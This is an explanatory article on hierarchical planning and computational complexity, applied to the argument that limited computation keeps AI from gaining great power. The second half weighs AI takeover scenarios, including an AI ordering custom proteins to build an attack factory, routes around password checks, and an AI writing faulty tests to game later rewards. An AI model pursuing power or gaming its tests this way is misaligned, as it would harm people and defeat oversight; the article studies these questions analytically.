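# Hierarchical abstraction and long-horizon goals for planners with limited computation

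## Planning as search, and why long plans are expensive

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one. A planner can find one by comparing possible sequences before acting, but the number of sequences grows very quickly with their length. Hierarchical abstraction is a family of methods for shortening this search. The planner first plans a few large steps, then fills in the details of each. These methods are nearly as old as the field. They also matter for AI safety, because some writers argue that a machine with limited computation could not find the long plans needed to gain great power.

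### States, actions and the number of plans

Suppose a shopkeeper wants to open a second shop in another city. The *state* is everything about her situation that matters to the plan, including whether she has premises and a licence, who works for her, what stock she has and how much money is left. A *primitive action* is something she can do without further planning, such as phoning a letting agent. A *plan* is a sequence of primitive actions that turns the starting state into one that satisfies the goal. Hers might begin with searching the listings, phoning an agent, buying a train ticket, travelling to the city and measuring the shop floor. Once she has added the actions needed to negotiate the lease, get the licence, pass the inspection, hire a manager and stock the shop, the plan could easily contain several hundred actions.

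The *horizon* is how far a plan or its consequences extend, measured in steps or time. The *branching factor* is the number of actions available at each step. With b actions at each step, there are b × b possible sequences of two steps and b^d of d steps. Ten choices at each of 16 steps give 10^16 sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need 116 days. At 20 steps it would need about 3,200 years. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time. A *bounded planner*, an agent that must choose its actions with limited computing time and memory, therefore cannot plan the shop by comparing whole sequences of phone calls and train tickets.

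The count b^d overstates the work when different orders of the same actions lead to the same state. Phoning the agent and then buying the ticket leaves the shopkeeper in the same state as doing them in the reverse order, so a planner that remembers which states it has reached needs to follow up only one of the two orders. Helmert (2009), in *Computational complexity of classical planning*, notes that planning takes time polynomial in the size of the transition system, the complete map of states and the actions connecting them. (Polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, is far slower than exponential growth, such as 2^n.) But the planner receives only a short description of that system, and a description with n true-or-false conditions allows 2^n states, about a thousand for 10 conditions and about 10^30 for 100. Remembering states therefore avoids work that grows exponentially with the length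 of the plan, but the work can still grow exponentially with the number of conditions in the description.

### What the worst case settles

*Classical planning* covers problems in which the planner knows the starting state and every action has exactly one outcome. The standard simple language for these problems is STRIPS, developed at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. Each action has a list of conditions that must hold beforehand and a list of conditions that it makes true or false. Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem's description, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in that a fast method for any one of them would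 yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

One half of Bylander's proof shows that planning needs little memory. A computer can check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another by trying every possible halfway state and running the same check on each half, now with N/2 steps, until it reaches single actions. The halving goes only about log N levels deep, so the computer holds few states in memory at once. This takes an enormous amount of time because nothing in the method indicates which halfway state is right. The other half of the proof translates the workings of any computer with polynomial memory into a planning problem whose actions have at most two preconditions and two postconditions. A planner that was fast on every problem could therefore quickly solve any problem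 such a computer can solve. This holds however the planner is designed, and Bylander lists hierarchical planners among those the result covers.

A PSPACE-complete class can still consist largely of easy problems. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, point out that most benchmark problems in planning are NP-complete or easier. NP is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, even if finding one is slow. They trace much of the gap to plan length. In the worst case the shortest plan is exponentially long, but many applications never produce such a case. When they measured difficulty against plan length as well as description size, planning with simple actions was NP-complete. That still gives no guarantee of finding a plan quickly, but the remaining difficulty lies in finding the plan rather than in its length.

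Researchers do not yet know how simple actions must be to rule out exponentially long plans. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) studied actions with one precondition and one effect, and used a logic solver to find the longest plan that small problems can require. With five true-or-false variables, which allow 32 states, no problem needs more than 29 actions. With six, the number of states doubles to 64, but the limit rises only to 39. They could not determine the limit for seven.

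The blocks world, a toy problem in which a robot restacks blocks one at a time, shows that a problem can be easy even if it belongs to a hard class. In Bylander's encoding, ten blocks already take 110 conditions and 900 actions. Yet anyone can solve every instance by putting all the blocks on the table and building the required stacks from the bottom up. But earlier researchers, whom Bylander cites, had proved that finding the *shortest* plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP. So how much computation planning takes depends a good deal on whether the planner needs the best plan or just a plan.

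Some evidence suggests that the blocks world is not a special case. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner tested a search that discards most of the states it finds. At width 1, it keeps a new state only if that state makes some single fact true for the first time in the search. At width 2, it also keeps states that produce a new pair of facts, and so on. The number of states kept at width 2 therefore grows like n² rather than 2^n. Lipovetzky and Geffner split standard benchmark problems into 37,921 single-goal problems. On average across the domains, width 1 was enough for 37% of problems and width 2 for another 51%. Within two hours and two gigabytes of memory, the method solved over 90% of the problems, while ordinary breadth-first search solved fewer than a quarter.

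However, in one version of a scheduling domain called OpenStacks, every single-goal problem had a width above 2. The original benchmarks also join several goals together, which Lipovetzky and Geffner identify as the source of the difficulty. These problems are also compact, and someone has already listed every relevant condition. Low width among such problems makes it plausible that useful problems are often much easier than the worst case, but we can't use it to estimate the difficulty of a problem like the shop, where working out which conditions to list is part of the work.

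### Uncertain outcomes, value and discounting

A fixed sequence of actions can't adapt when a landlord refuses an offer or an inspector arrives late. The usual model of choice under such uncertainty is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes an MDP as having states, actions, probabilities for the next state, which depend only on the present state and action, and a reward, a number that scores each step. In an MDP, the planner looks for a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state it might reach.

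Comparing policies requires a single score for a stream of rewards. The standard choice is the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The *value function* gives, for each state, the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows a particular policy.

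The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), so the whole infinite future counts for as much as 1/(1−γ) undiscounted steps. This is roughly the *effective horizon*: 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Murphy also interprets 1−γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so that the agent expects to last about 1/(1−γ) steps. The cut-off is gradual. At γ = 0.99, about 63% of the total weight falls within the first 100 steps, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its face value. If each step is a day, this is how little a shop's first profit after 500 days would count. With weekly steps and the same γ, that profit would count for almost half its face value, because it would be only about 71 steps away.

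The value of a state also equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An agent that knew the values under the best policy could therefore act perfectly by looking one step ahead, however long the horizon. For an MDP small enough to write out as a table, standard methods compute these values directly. But the table needs an entry for every state, and the number of states again doubles with each condition added to the description.

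A discount factor close to 1 gives weight to rewards a thousand steps away, but it does not supply the computation needed to find the actions that lead to them. An AI system can therefore value rewards that are further ahead than it can search.

### What to expect of a bounded planner

If no real agent can compare all its options, it is odd to judge one by whether it finds the best action. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) proposed replacing the economists' picture of a person who always finds the optimum with a model of choice for organisms of limited computational ability. This became known as *bounded rationality*, a term that now covers a wide range of accounts of effective behaviour in several disciplines, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Simon's own work dealt mainly with *satisficing*, in which the agent deliberates until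 it reaches an option that meets a level fixed in advance, then stops. A shopkeeper who takes the first dry premises under a certain rent is satisficing, and so is the robot that puts every block on the table.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credit Simon with describing real decision-makers but find no general method in his work for designing good ones. They compare four standards, including perfect, calculative and metalevel rationality. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which is impossible in a non-trivial environment because choosing takes time. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been right when it started thinking. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. A metalevel rational agent chooses the best computations to perform before acting,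 but making that choice also takes computation, often more than solving the original problem.

Russell and Subramanian propose *bounded optimality*. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program that could run on the same machine in the same environment. The designer can optimise over programs ahead of time, so the agent need not solve an impossible problem before each move. Russell and Subramanian show that one can construct such agents for a simple class of machines, and illustrate this with an automated mail sorter. Nobody has done the same for anything like a general-purpose planner.

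The definition is still useful for reasoning about long plans. A bounded-optimal program need not search exhaustively. It might store ready-made routines or plan in large steps if that brings better results on its hardware. So the 10^16 sequences above are a good reason to think that calculative rationality is out of reach in practice, but they don't show how well the best feasible program would do.

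### Three meanings of abstraction

The most common way to handle the explosion is to plan at a coarser grain. Bäckström and Jonsson's *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning* describes the general method, which is to turn the problem into a simpler abstract one, solve that, and use the result to find a solution to the original. They warn that abstraction can greatly speed up the search but can also backfire. Their formal framework maps the states of the two problems separately from the labels on the actions. This separation is useful because people use "abstraction" to mean at least three different things.

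*Merging states* means treating several states as one. The shopkeeper might consider only whether they have a lease, and ignore which street the premises are on. *Bundling actions* means treating a sequence of actions as one. "View the premises" can stand for buying a ticket, taking the train, meeting the agent and coming home. *Setting subgoals* means choosing an intermediate condition, such as a signed lease, without yet deciding how to reach it.

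A planner can use any of these without the others, but on some problems one alone is not enough. Korf (1985) gave the example of the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. Its goal divides naturally into subgoals, but all the algorithms known to him had to undo subgoals already achieved to reach the rest. To address this, he searched for useful sequences of moves, which he called macro-operators.

In the case of the shop, the three can work together. The several hundred small actions become four: obtain a lease, obtain a licence, hire staff, and buy stock. Each is an *abstract step*, which stands for many possible sequences of primitive actions. Filling it in with more detailed steps, down to phone calls and signatures, is called *refinement*. Four steps have only 24 possible orders, and fewer if the shopkeeper needs an address before she can apply for the licence. Her plan is this short because she already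 knew what a shop needs and assumed that she could arrange the four things more or less separately. That assumption fails if the lease forbids cooking and the licence is for a café, and she could not have seen this conflict from the four-step plan.

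## The argument that limited computation keeps AI from acquiring power

The *computational barrier* is the claim that limited computation keeps an agent from finding the long plans needed to acquire great power. Opening a shop takes several hundred small actions. Taking control of a country would presumably take far more, and many people would try to prevent it. If a bounded planner can't compare whole plans even for opening a shop, it might seem to have no chance of taking control of a country.

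### The premises

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. *Length:* gaining great power takes a long plan.
2. *Cost:* finding a long plan takes more computation than any real agent has.
3. *Conclusion:* no real agent will find a plan for gaining great power.

The conclusion follows only if "long" means the same thing in both premises. A plan can be long because it takes ten years or involves thousands of people, but the computation needed to find it depends on how many choices the planner has to search through together. A ten-year plan may contain few such choices. The argument also assumes that an agent needs the whole plan before it starts, but an agent that took one good opportunity after another might become powerful without ever having a long plan.

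Hardly anyone defends the argument in full. In 2022 two computer scientists, Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, gave some support to the length premise. They suggested that a takeover might require setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without being detected. But they did not defend the cost premise as stated above. A researcher in computational physics has defended something close to it, though only for one particular takeover plan. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, holds that perfect pursuit of a goal is computationally intractable, which is a weaker claim than the cost premise. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

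Some people reject the length premise. When Barak and Edelman posted *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* on the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would instead make short, simple plans in areas where it did have an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks.

### Search, prediction and learning

Long plans are hard for at least three reasons, and discussions of the barrier often run them together.

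*Search* is the difficulty of choosing among too many plans. In chess, the rules determine the position each move produces, but no program can follow every line of play to the end of the game. Unlimited computation would remove this difficulty.

*Prediction* is the difficulty of working out what a plan would do, and it arises even when there is only one plan to consider. Sometimes the planner knows the relevant laws but lacks the computation to apply them. In other cases it lacks information, and more computation helps very little. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather ten times more precisely would then extend the useful forecast by about a week, and a thousand times more precisely by less than three weeks. In the extreme case of a bet on a coin toss, the planner has only two options, and more computation doesn't improve its odds at all.

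The *learning signal* is the information that an agent in training gets from its rewards. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to reward. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, most attempts may never reach it. With a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, about 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, one in 23,000 survives 1,000, and one in about 540 million survives 2,000. This makes it harder for an agent to learn the skill through reward, but an agent that already had the skill, or had learned it in some other way, would not face this difficulty when making a plan.

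The premise that long-horizon planning takes too much computation is mainly about search. Most of the published arguments are about prediction or the learning signal, so they give less direct support than they seem to for the claim that limited computation keeps AI from acquiring power.

### Barak and Edelman on long horizons

Barak and Edelman assume that some future system will far outperform humans in many fields, and they accept for the sake of argument that an AI could carry out strategies lasting years. They claim that AI would not have much of a "competitive advantage" in long-term planning, but say explicitly that they do not consider such planning impossible for AI.

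Barak and Edelman compare an AI that has long-term goals with humans who have powerful AI tools. These tools would do work that people can judge on its merits, such as writing software or designing a bridge. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second firm would have an overwhelming advantage. If they are right, an AI could be excellent at planning and still fail to take over, because its opponents would be nearly as capable.

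Barak and Edelman's main reason is that skill brings diminishing returns at long horizons. Weather forecasts have improved greatly with technology, but their accuracy still falls sharply with each extra day. Heavy numerical simulation is most useful over days to weeks, and beyond some point the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where outcomes depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. A chess program can search a huge tree of moves and countermoves to check that sacrificing its queen is worthwhile, but they think unforeseen events would make such a strategy far less useful in a company.

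This seems right about some forecasts, but it isn't clear how much it limits the pursuit of power. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the essay misapplied chaos theory, because systems where small errors eventually wipe out all information about the starting point stay within a limited range of states, while wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time without settling down. The authors' side replied that the future can be split into a trend, which a simple rule captures about as well as anything can, and noise, which nobody can predict.

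That reply is about forecasting, but an agent can prepare for a future it can't forecast. The shopkeeper doesn't need to know next year's rents to see that she will be better off with savings. This is the intuition behind *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with many different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. An agent can also revise its plan as events unfold, and then it needs accurate predictions only as far ahead as its next few decisions.

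Grace points out that in a contest the value of doing better depends on the opponent's performance, so the returns to skill need not diminish while both sides keep competing. Planning slightly further ahead than the opponent may be enough to win. A small advantage could therefore matter a lot at shorter horizons, though not at horizons where nobody can beat the rule of thumb.

The prediction argument is also in tension with the premise that good long-term plans take too much computation to find. If elaborate long-term plans are worthless because nobody can foresee their effects, then the best plans available are fairly simple. A planner with limited computation has a better chance of finding those, and it would lose nothing by missing the elaborate ones.

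### The evidence from chief executives

Barak and Edelman also cite data on Swedish men's average scores on the army's cognitive tests, by occupation. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the population average, and members of parliament about 0.7. Doctors scored about 1.2 above, and economists about 1. Yet the executives earned 1.9 million kronor a year on average, three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers, around three standard deviations above average.

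Several LessWrong readers pointed out that IQ-like scores are a weak guide here. One noted that a chief executive also needs charisma, emotional intelligence and luck. Few people are exceptional in any one of these respects, and far fewer are exceptional in all of them. A company that selects for the whole combination will therefore usually end up with someone whose test score is good but not extraordinary, even if a higher score would always help. Barak and Edelman anticipate a related objection, that companies may be choosing badly. They argue that companies pay their executives so much that they would have a strong incentive to hire cleverer ones if that worked better.

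In the same data, executives of larger firms scored higher, with averages about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean at firms with 10 to 24 employees and about 0.6 at firms with 25 to 249. This is compatible with cognitive ability mattering more in bigger jobs. But averages by occupation reflect who gets a job and don't measure how much better a more able person would do it. They also cover only the range of human ability, which makes it difficult to draw conclusions about a machine that can read every document a company produces.

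### Rewards that arrive late

Barak and Edelman also argue that the training signal in reinforcement learning *may* shrink exponentially with the horizon, because at each step the agent can take an action that leads to a dead end. This is the calculation behind the one-in-23,000 figure above. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning, could get around the problem partly because the rules allow relatively few moves, and partly because it could return to the same position and try something else. A company can't launch the same product in the same market a thousand times and keep the best result.

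They conclude from this that there will be powerful AI systems trained on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word of a text. They add that such training would not reliably produce a particular long-term goal unless pursuing that goal was connected to doing well on the short-term objective. Their example is an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. If training rewards each task separately, it does not favour writing a faulty test now, and accepting a low score for it, in order to collect high scores later.

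The exponential decline occurs when the only reward comes at the end and the agent has to find it by chance. It is much less of a problem if the agent starts with relevant knowledge, or if trainers also reward it for reaching subgoals. The decline is therefore a serious obstacle to one way of training long-term planners, but the argument does not establish how far other methods can avoid it.

### The cost of simulating the world

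The argument from computational physics concerns predictions that are hard to calculate even though the laws are known. Its example is the *band gap*, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which helps determine the colour of an LED and the behaviour of a transistor. In principle, the Schrödinger equation gives the band gap. But the electrons all affect one another, so the calculation has to track their positions jointly. Even if space is divided into only ten points in each direction, describing the 28 electrons in a salt crystal's repeating unit would take about 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

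Physicists therefore use approximations. A fast one called LDA takes time proportional to the cube of the number of electrons, and often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A better one called GW takes time proportional to the fourth power, and even its full version misses the measured band gap of diamond, a very simple crystal, by 8%. If LDA needs one minute for 100 electrons and GW needs 100 minutes, LDA would need about two years for 10,000 electrons and GW about 19,000 years, so even polynomial growth can put a calculation out of reach.

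The physicist applies this to a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, in which an AI orders custom proteins over the internet and persuades someone to mix them. The result is a microscopic factory, which builds the machinery for a sudden attack on everyone at once. The AI would have to get several designs right, each depending on the one before, with almost no experiments. The physicist guesses that persuading the person would be easy but most of the design work would not, and puts the chance that at least one step is computationally out of reach above 99%. The physicist says that this guess about one plan does not show that world domination in general is out of reach. An AI could also do experiments in place of calculations, but experiments take time, go wrong and may attract attention, so people would have more chances to stop it.

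Critics mostly replied that proving a problem intractable in one model doesn't rule out other routes to the same goal. In another of the physicist's examples, an AI tries to guess an employee's password from a week of chat. If the password is the name of the employee's first cat, the chat may contain no information about it, and no amount of computation will help. But the AI could instead look for a flaw in the software that checks the password. Attackers have often defeated mathematically secure ciphers in a similar way, by measuring how long a machine takes to run them. Critics also noted that a hard class of problems can have easy members, as the blocks world does.

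The physicist reasonably replied that if every refuted plan can be replaced by an unspecified better one that a superior intelligence would surely think of, then no evidence about what is computable could count against a takeover. Some tasks are impossible, and anyone who thinks a workable plan exists should give reasons.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly answering different questions. A plan that needs five difficult steps fails if any one of them fails, so specific, elaborate scenarios are unlikely. But an agent seeking power needs only one plan that works, and it can avoid plans that depend on calculations it can't do. To show that limited computation is a barrier, one would have to show that every plan requires either such a calculation or enough experiments to give the agent away. Neither the band gap nor the difficulty of one scenario comes close to showing this.

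### Agents that only approximate their goals

Grace starts from the ideal of *utility maximisation*, which means always doing whatever best serves a fixed scale of values, given one's beliefs. Like perfect rationality, this takes more computation than any real agent has. Every real system with goals is therefore what she calls a *pseudo-agent*, which pushes towards certain outcomes without being a utility maximiser.

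Pseudo-agents vary widely. Grace's spectrum starts with a thermostat, then a system that also controls the windows, and much later reaches one that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She also imagines a household robot made of a vast number of fixed rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house very reliably, but because it would not search for new ways to do this, there would be no reason to expect it to seize control of anything for that purpose.

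Grace uses this to question whether AI systems with goals would want to control everything, rather than whether they could. The usual argument that they would want control relies on their behaving like maximisers, but a pseudo-agent may ignore many opportunities that a maximiser would take. She doesn't conclude that pseudo-agents are safe. Humans are pseudo-agents too, and she thinks they already resemble maximisers closely enough to be alarming.

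Rulers and company founders have gained power without ever computing the best possible plan, which also shows why her point can't by itself support the barrier. If the premise about computation means that no agent can find the best long plan, it is almost certainly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent may need only a plan that is good enough. The conclusion follows more easily if the premise means that no agent can find any adequate long plan, but the intractability of perfect maximisation is then no longer evidence for the premise.

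Grace discusses limits on planning when she considers how much room there is to improve on human performance. In one possible future she describes, plans can become only slightly more complicated than today's before the world's uncertainties overwhelm them. She guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement in the areas that matter, though she doesn't find this obvious.

### The hierarchical reply

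Hierarchical planning is one reply to the premise that long plans take too much computation to find. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, but the computation needed to find one does not have to. A planner with suitable subgoals can search for a way to reach each one separately. If every search is short, the planner may be able to find a plan with thousands of primitive actions using limited computation.

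The claim holds only if the subgoals are reachable, they lead to the final goal, and the way the planner reaches one doesn't usually ruin the others, as a lease that forbids cooking would ruin a plan to open a café. The planner must also be able to obtain the subgoals with its limited computation. The reply therefore shows at most that a bounded planner can make *some* long plans. Showing that these include plans for gaining great power requires a separate argument that such plans can be divided into subgoals that meet these conditions.

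The reply addresses search directly but helps much less with prediction. A planner can treat "win the election" as one abstract step, but it still has to predict how the voters will behave, and no set of subgoals reduces the computation needed to simulate a protein. At best, an agent that plans in large steps can leave the details of later steps until it has seen how the earlier ones turned out, so it has less to predict in advance. Subgoals can help with the learning signal if reaching them earns a reward, but someone, or the agent itself, must first work out which subgoals are worth rewarding.

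## How subgoals and abstract levels shorten the search

Hierarchical planning shortens the search by dividing a long plan into short ones. The earlier 16-step plan, with ten choices at each step, has 10^16 possible sequences. If someone tells the planner three states that a good plan passes through, after steps 4, 8 and 12, it only has to find four short plans, each leading from one known state to the next. Each short plan has 10^4 possible sequences, so the planner examines at most 4 × 10^4, or 40,000, in total.

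The number falls so far because the planner adds the four searches instead of multiplying them. Without the intermediate states, it must combine each of the 10,000 possible openings with each of the 10,000 continuations, and so on for the remaining legs. Once it has a target state for step 4, it can keep one opening that leads there and discard the rest.

The planner usually has to find the intermediate states itself. If it must choose four abstract steps, again with ten choices for each, it has another 10^4 candidates to examine, for a total of about 5 × 10^4. At a billion sequences per second, that takes 50 microseconds instead of 116 days.

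This calculation assumes that the four legs are equally long and independent, and that the planner never has to go back and choose a different abstract plan.

If the planner knows each intermediate state completely, the legs are independent, because each has a fixed start and a fixed end. A subgoal usually specifies only part of the state. "Have a signed lease" leaves open which premises the shopkeeper has rented and how much money she has left. Many states satisfy it, and the first one the planner finds may be a bad place to start the next leg.

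The size of the search depends heavily on the lengths of the legs. Legs of 3, 4, 4 and 5 steps require searching 121,000 sequences, which is still very few. Legs of 2, 2, 4 and 8 steps require about 100 million, and legs of 1, 1, 1 and 13 require ten trillion. The longest leg accounts for nearly all the sequences. In 1987 Korf proposed *subgoal distance*, roughly the number of primitive actions needed to get from one subgoal to the next, as a basic measure of a problem's difficulty. If the planner has to undo earlier subgoals to reach the next one, as Korf had observed with the Rubik's Cube, the extra moves make the leg longer.

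By this measure, a long plan can be easier to find than a short one. A planner with the right subgoals could find a 4,000-step plan by searching a thousand four-step legs, which takes ten million sequences in total. That is a billionth of the number it would search for a 16-step plan without subgoals. The computational barrier's premise about the computation required could therefore hold only for plans whose subgoals are far apart or hard to identify.

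### ABSTRIPS

A planner can make an abstract plan by ignoring some of the conditions that actions require. Earl Sacerdoti's ABSTRIPS (1974), an early hierarchical planner, did this with STRIPS problems. According to Knoblock's *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (1994), ABSTRIPS gave each precondition a number, its *criticality*, and at each level ignored every precondition whose number fell below a threshold.

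Suppose a robot in a storeroom has to fetch a box from an office on the other side of a corridor. To push a box through a doorway, there must be a doorway between the two rooms, the robot must be in the same room as the box, the door must be open and the robot must be standing next to the box. If the preconditions have criticalities in that order, planning could go as follows:

1. At the top level, only the existence of doorways counts. The planner decides to push the box from the office into the corridor, then from the corridor into the storeroom.
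2. The planner lowers the threshold, and the robot's room now counts too. Since the robot starts in the storeroom, the planner inserts a walk to the office before the first push.
3. The planner lowers the threshold again, so that closed doors count. It inserts actions to open the doors along the route.
4. At the bottom level, the robot's exact position counts as well. The planner inserts the steps that bring the robot up to the doors and the box, and the robot can carry out the resulting plan.

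The planner saves work by ignoring doors until it has a route. A planner that starts at the most detailed level might consider opening every door in the building, including those that lead nowhere useful. But putting doors off saves much less work if the planner often finds a locked door on its chosen route and has to look for another.

The best ranking depends on the goal. Knoblock points out that the robot can treat doors as a detail when it only has to move boxes, because it can open them as needed. If the goal requires a particular door to be closed, the robot may have to plan a whole route to reach that door, so the door belongs at a higher level. He built ALPINE, a program that makes a new hierarchy for each problem. In his tests, its abstractions were significantly better than those of ABSTRIPS.

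### From exponential to linear

*Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (Montgomery and Durfee, 1993) credits Korf and Knoblock with showing that abstraction can reduce search complexity from exponential to linear. The derivation generalises the 16-step calculation.

Let the plan have n steps, with b choices at each. An abstract plan with k steps divides it into k legs of n/k steps. Finding the abstract plan requires searching up to b^k sequences, and filling it in requires searching up to k × b^(n/k) more. Too few abstract steps leave long legs to search, while too many make the abstract plan itself hard to find. For the 16-step plan, two abstract steps give a total of about 200 million sequences, eight give about 100 million, and four give 50,000. The total is smallest near k = √n, where it is (√n + 1) × b^√n.

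That is far fewer sequences than b^n, but the number still grows exponentially with √n. At 400 steps, one abstract level leaves about 2 × 10^21 sequences to search, which would take the same computer more than 60,000 years.

The planner can reduce the search further by dividing the abstract plan in the same way. Suppose each step at one level becomes four steps at the level below. The planner starts with a four-step plan and expands it to 16 steps, then 64, then 256. It never searches more than four steps ahead. Reaching 256 steps takes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 searches. With ten choices per step, each search covers 10^4 sequences, for a total of 850,000.

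In general, the number of searches is (n − 1)/(k − 1), and each costs b^k. If k and b stay the same as the plan gets longer, the total grows in proportion to n. For ten choices per step and, in the last column, four steps per search, the numbers of sequences are:

| Steps in the plan | No abstraction | One abstract level | As many levels as needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10^16 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
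| 256 | 10^256 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 850,000 |
| 4,096 | 10^4096 | 6.5 × 10^65 | 13.7 million |

Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, derived the linear result from a set of assumptions, which Montgomery and Durfee reproduce:

1. The number of levels is the logarithm, to base k, of the length of the solution.
2. Each level has k times as many steps as the level above it.
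3. The subproblems are all the same size.
4. The planner finds the shortest solution, or one that is longer by at most a constant factor.
5. The planner backtracks only within a subproblem. It never has to revise another subproblem or return to a higher level.

The first assumption means that longer plans need more levels. A 4,096-step plan with k = 4 needs six. If the planner had only three levels, with the same ratio between them, its top-level plan would have 256 steps, and it would face 10^256 possible sequences before it filled in any details. The fifth assumption amounts to the property Bacchus and Yang describe in *The Downward Refinement Property*, that the planner can fill in every abstract solution without changing the abstract plan. Where this assumption fails, much of the saving can disappear.

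The assumptions are sufficient for the linear result, but abstraction can help even when some of them don't hold. Knoblock (1990) accepted in *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* that the assumptions would be hard to guarantee in general. He later tested ALPINE on puzzles, robot planning and machine-shop scheduling. ALPINE's hierarchies significantly reduced the search in all these domains and performed about as well as handwritten search rules. These tests support the use of abstraction outside ideal cases, though the planner always had a complete list of actions and conditions.

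The number of sequences grows linearly with the number of steps in the solution, but each step can still require a lot of computation. With 1,000 choices at each step instead of ten, a four-step search covers 10^12 sequences, and finding a 256-step plan takes about a day instead of a millisecond. The formula also assumes that the planner has as many choices at the abstract levels as at the bottom, and it leaves out the work of building the hierarchy.

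A planner with several processors can also save time by working on all the subproblems at the next level at once after it finishes a level. Montgomery and Durfee show that the elapsed time can then grow with the number of levels, which is only the logarithm of the plan's length. Ignoring the time to pass messages, finding the 4,096-step plan would take as long as six four-step searches instead of 1,365, but the last level would need 1,024 processors. The total computation doesn't fall, and in their experiments it rose because the processors had to communicate.

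### Shortest plans and good-enough plans

A planner that commits to an abstract plan can miss a shorter plan that passes through other states. It can instead use the abstract plan only as a guide. The standard method for this is A*, a search that ranks partial plans by the number of steps so far plus an estimate of the number remaining. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds a shortest plan. Ignoring preconditions gives such an estimate, because an easier version of a problem never needs a longer plan than the original.

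But the planner has to solve the easier version to get the estimate. Valtorta (2018) shows that searching a hierarchy of problems with some of their constraints removed does not, in general, reduce the total work of finding an optimal solution. It can do so only if there is a way to solve one of the easier problems with less computation. So ABSTRIPS-style abstraction can reduce the computation needed to find a plan when the planner accepts the first adequate way to fill in its outline, but generally not the computation needed to find the best plan.

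The loss in plan quality can be modest. In *Speeding Up Problem Solving by Abstraction*, Holte, Mkadmi and colleagues tested a method that groups the points of a network and plans between the groups first. On a road map of Pittsburgh, it followed almost 30 times fewer links than breadth-first search to find a route, and its routes were within 33% of the shortest possible length.

A factor of 30 is small compared with the factor of 200 billion in the 16-step example, mainly because breadth-first search on a map can record which junctions it has reached. The larger factor applies to a planner that would otherwise examine every sequence separately. How much computation abstraction saves therefore depends on how efficient the search would be without it.

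### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle meets all of Knoblock's assumptions. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the hierarchy leaves out the smallest disks first. With three disks, the most abstract problem contains only the largest, and its solution is a single move. At the next level, the middle disk is in the way, so the planner inserts a move to the spare peg before the largest disk moves, and another afterward to put the middle disk back on top of it. The plan now has three moves. At the bottom level, the planner inserts a move of the smallest disk before each of these three moves and one at the end, which makes seven.

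This works because a small disk can sit on any larger one. Moving it out of the way never disturbs the larger disks, so the planner never has to change moves it has already chosen. Each new level roughly doubles the length of the plan, and each gap needs only one extra move. The number of levels equals the number of disks, which is almost exactly the base-2 logarithm of the solution's length. When Montgomery and Durfee ran the puzzle on a computer, the solving time grew exponentially without abstraction and in proportion to the solution's length with abstraction.

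Knoblock also gave an algorithm that constructs this hierarchy automatically. ALPINE, the later version, compares the conditions that each action changes with the conditions it requires. Moving a large disk requires the smaller ones to be out of the way, whereas moving a small disk never requires moving a larger one. The algorithm records this as an arrow from the position of the large disk to the position of the small one. If arrows lead from one condition to another and back, it groups both at the same level. It then sorts the groups so that every remaining arrow points downwards, which puts the largest disk at the top.

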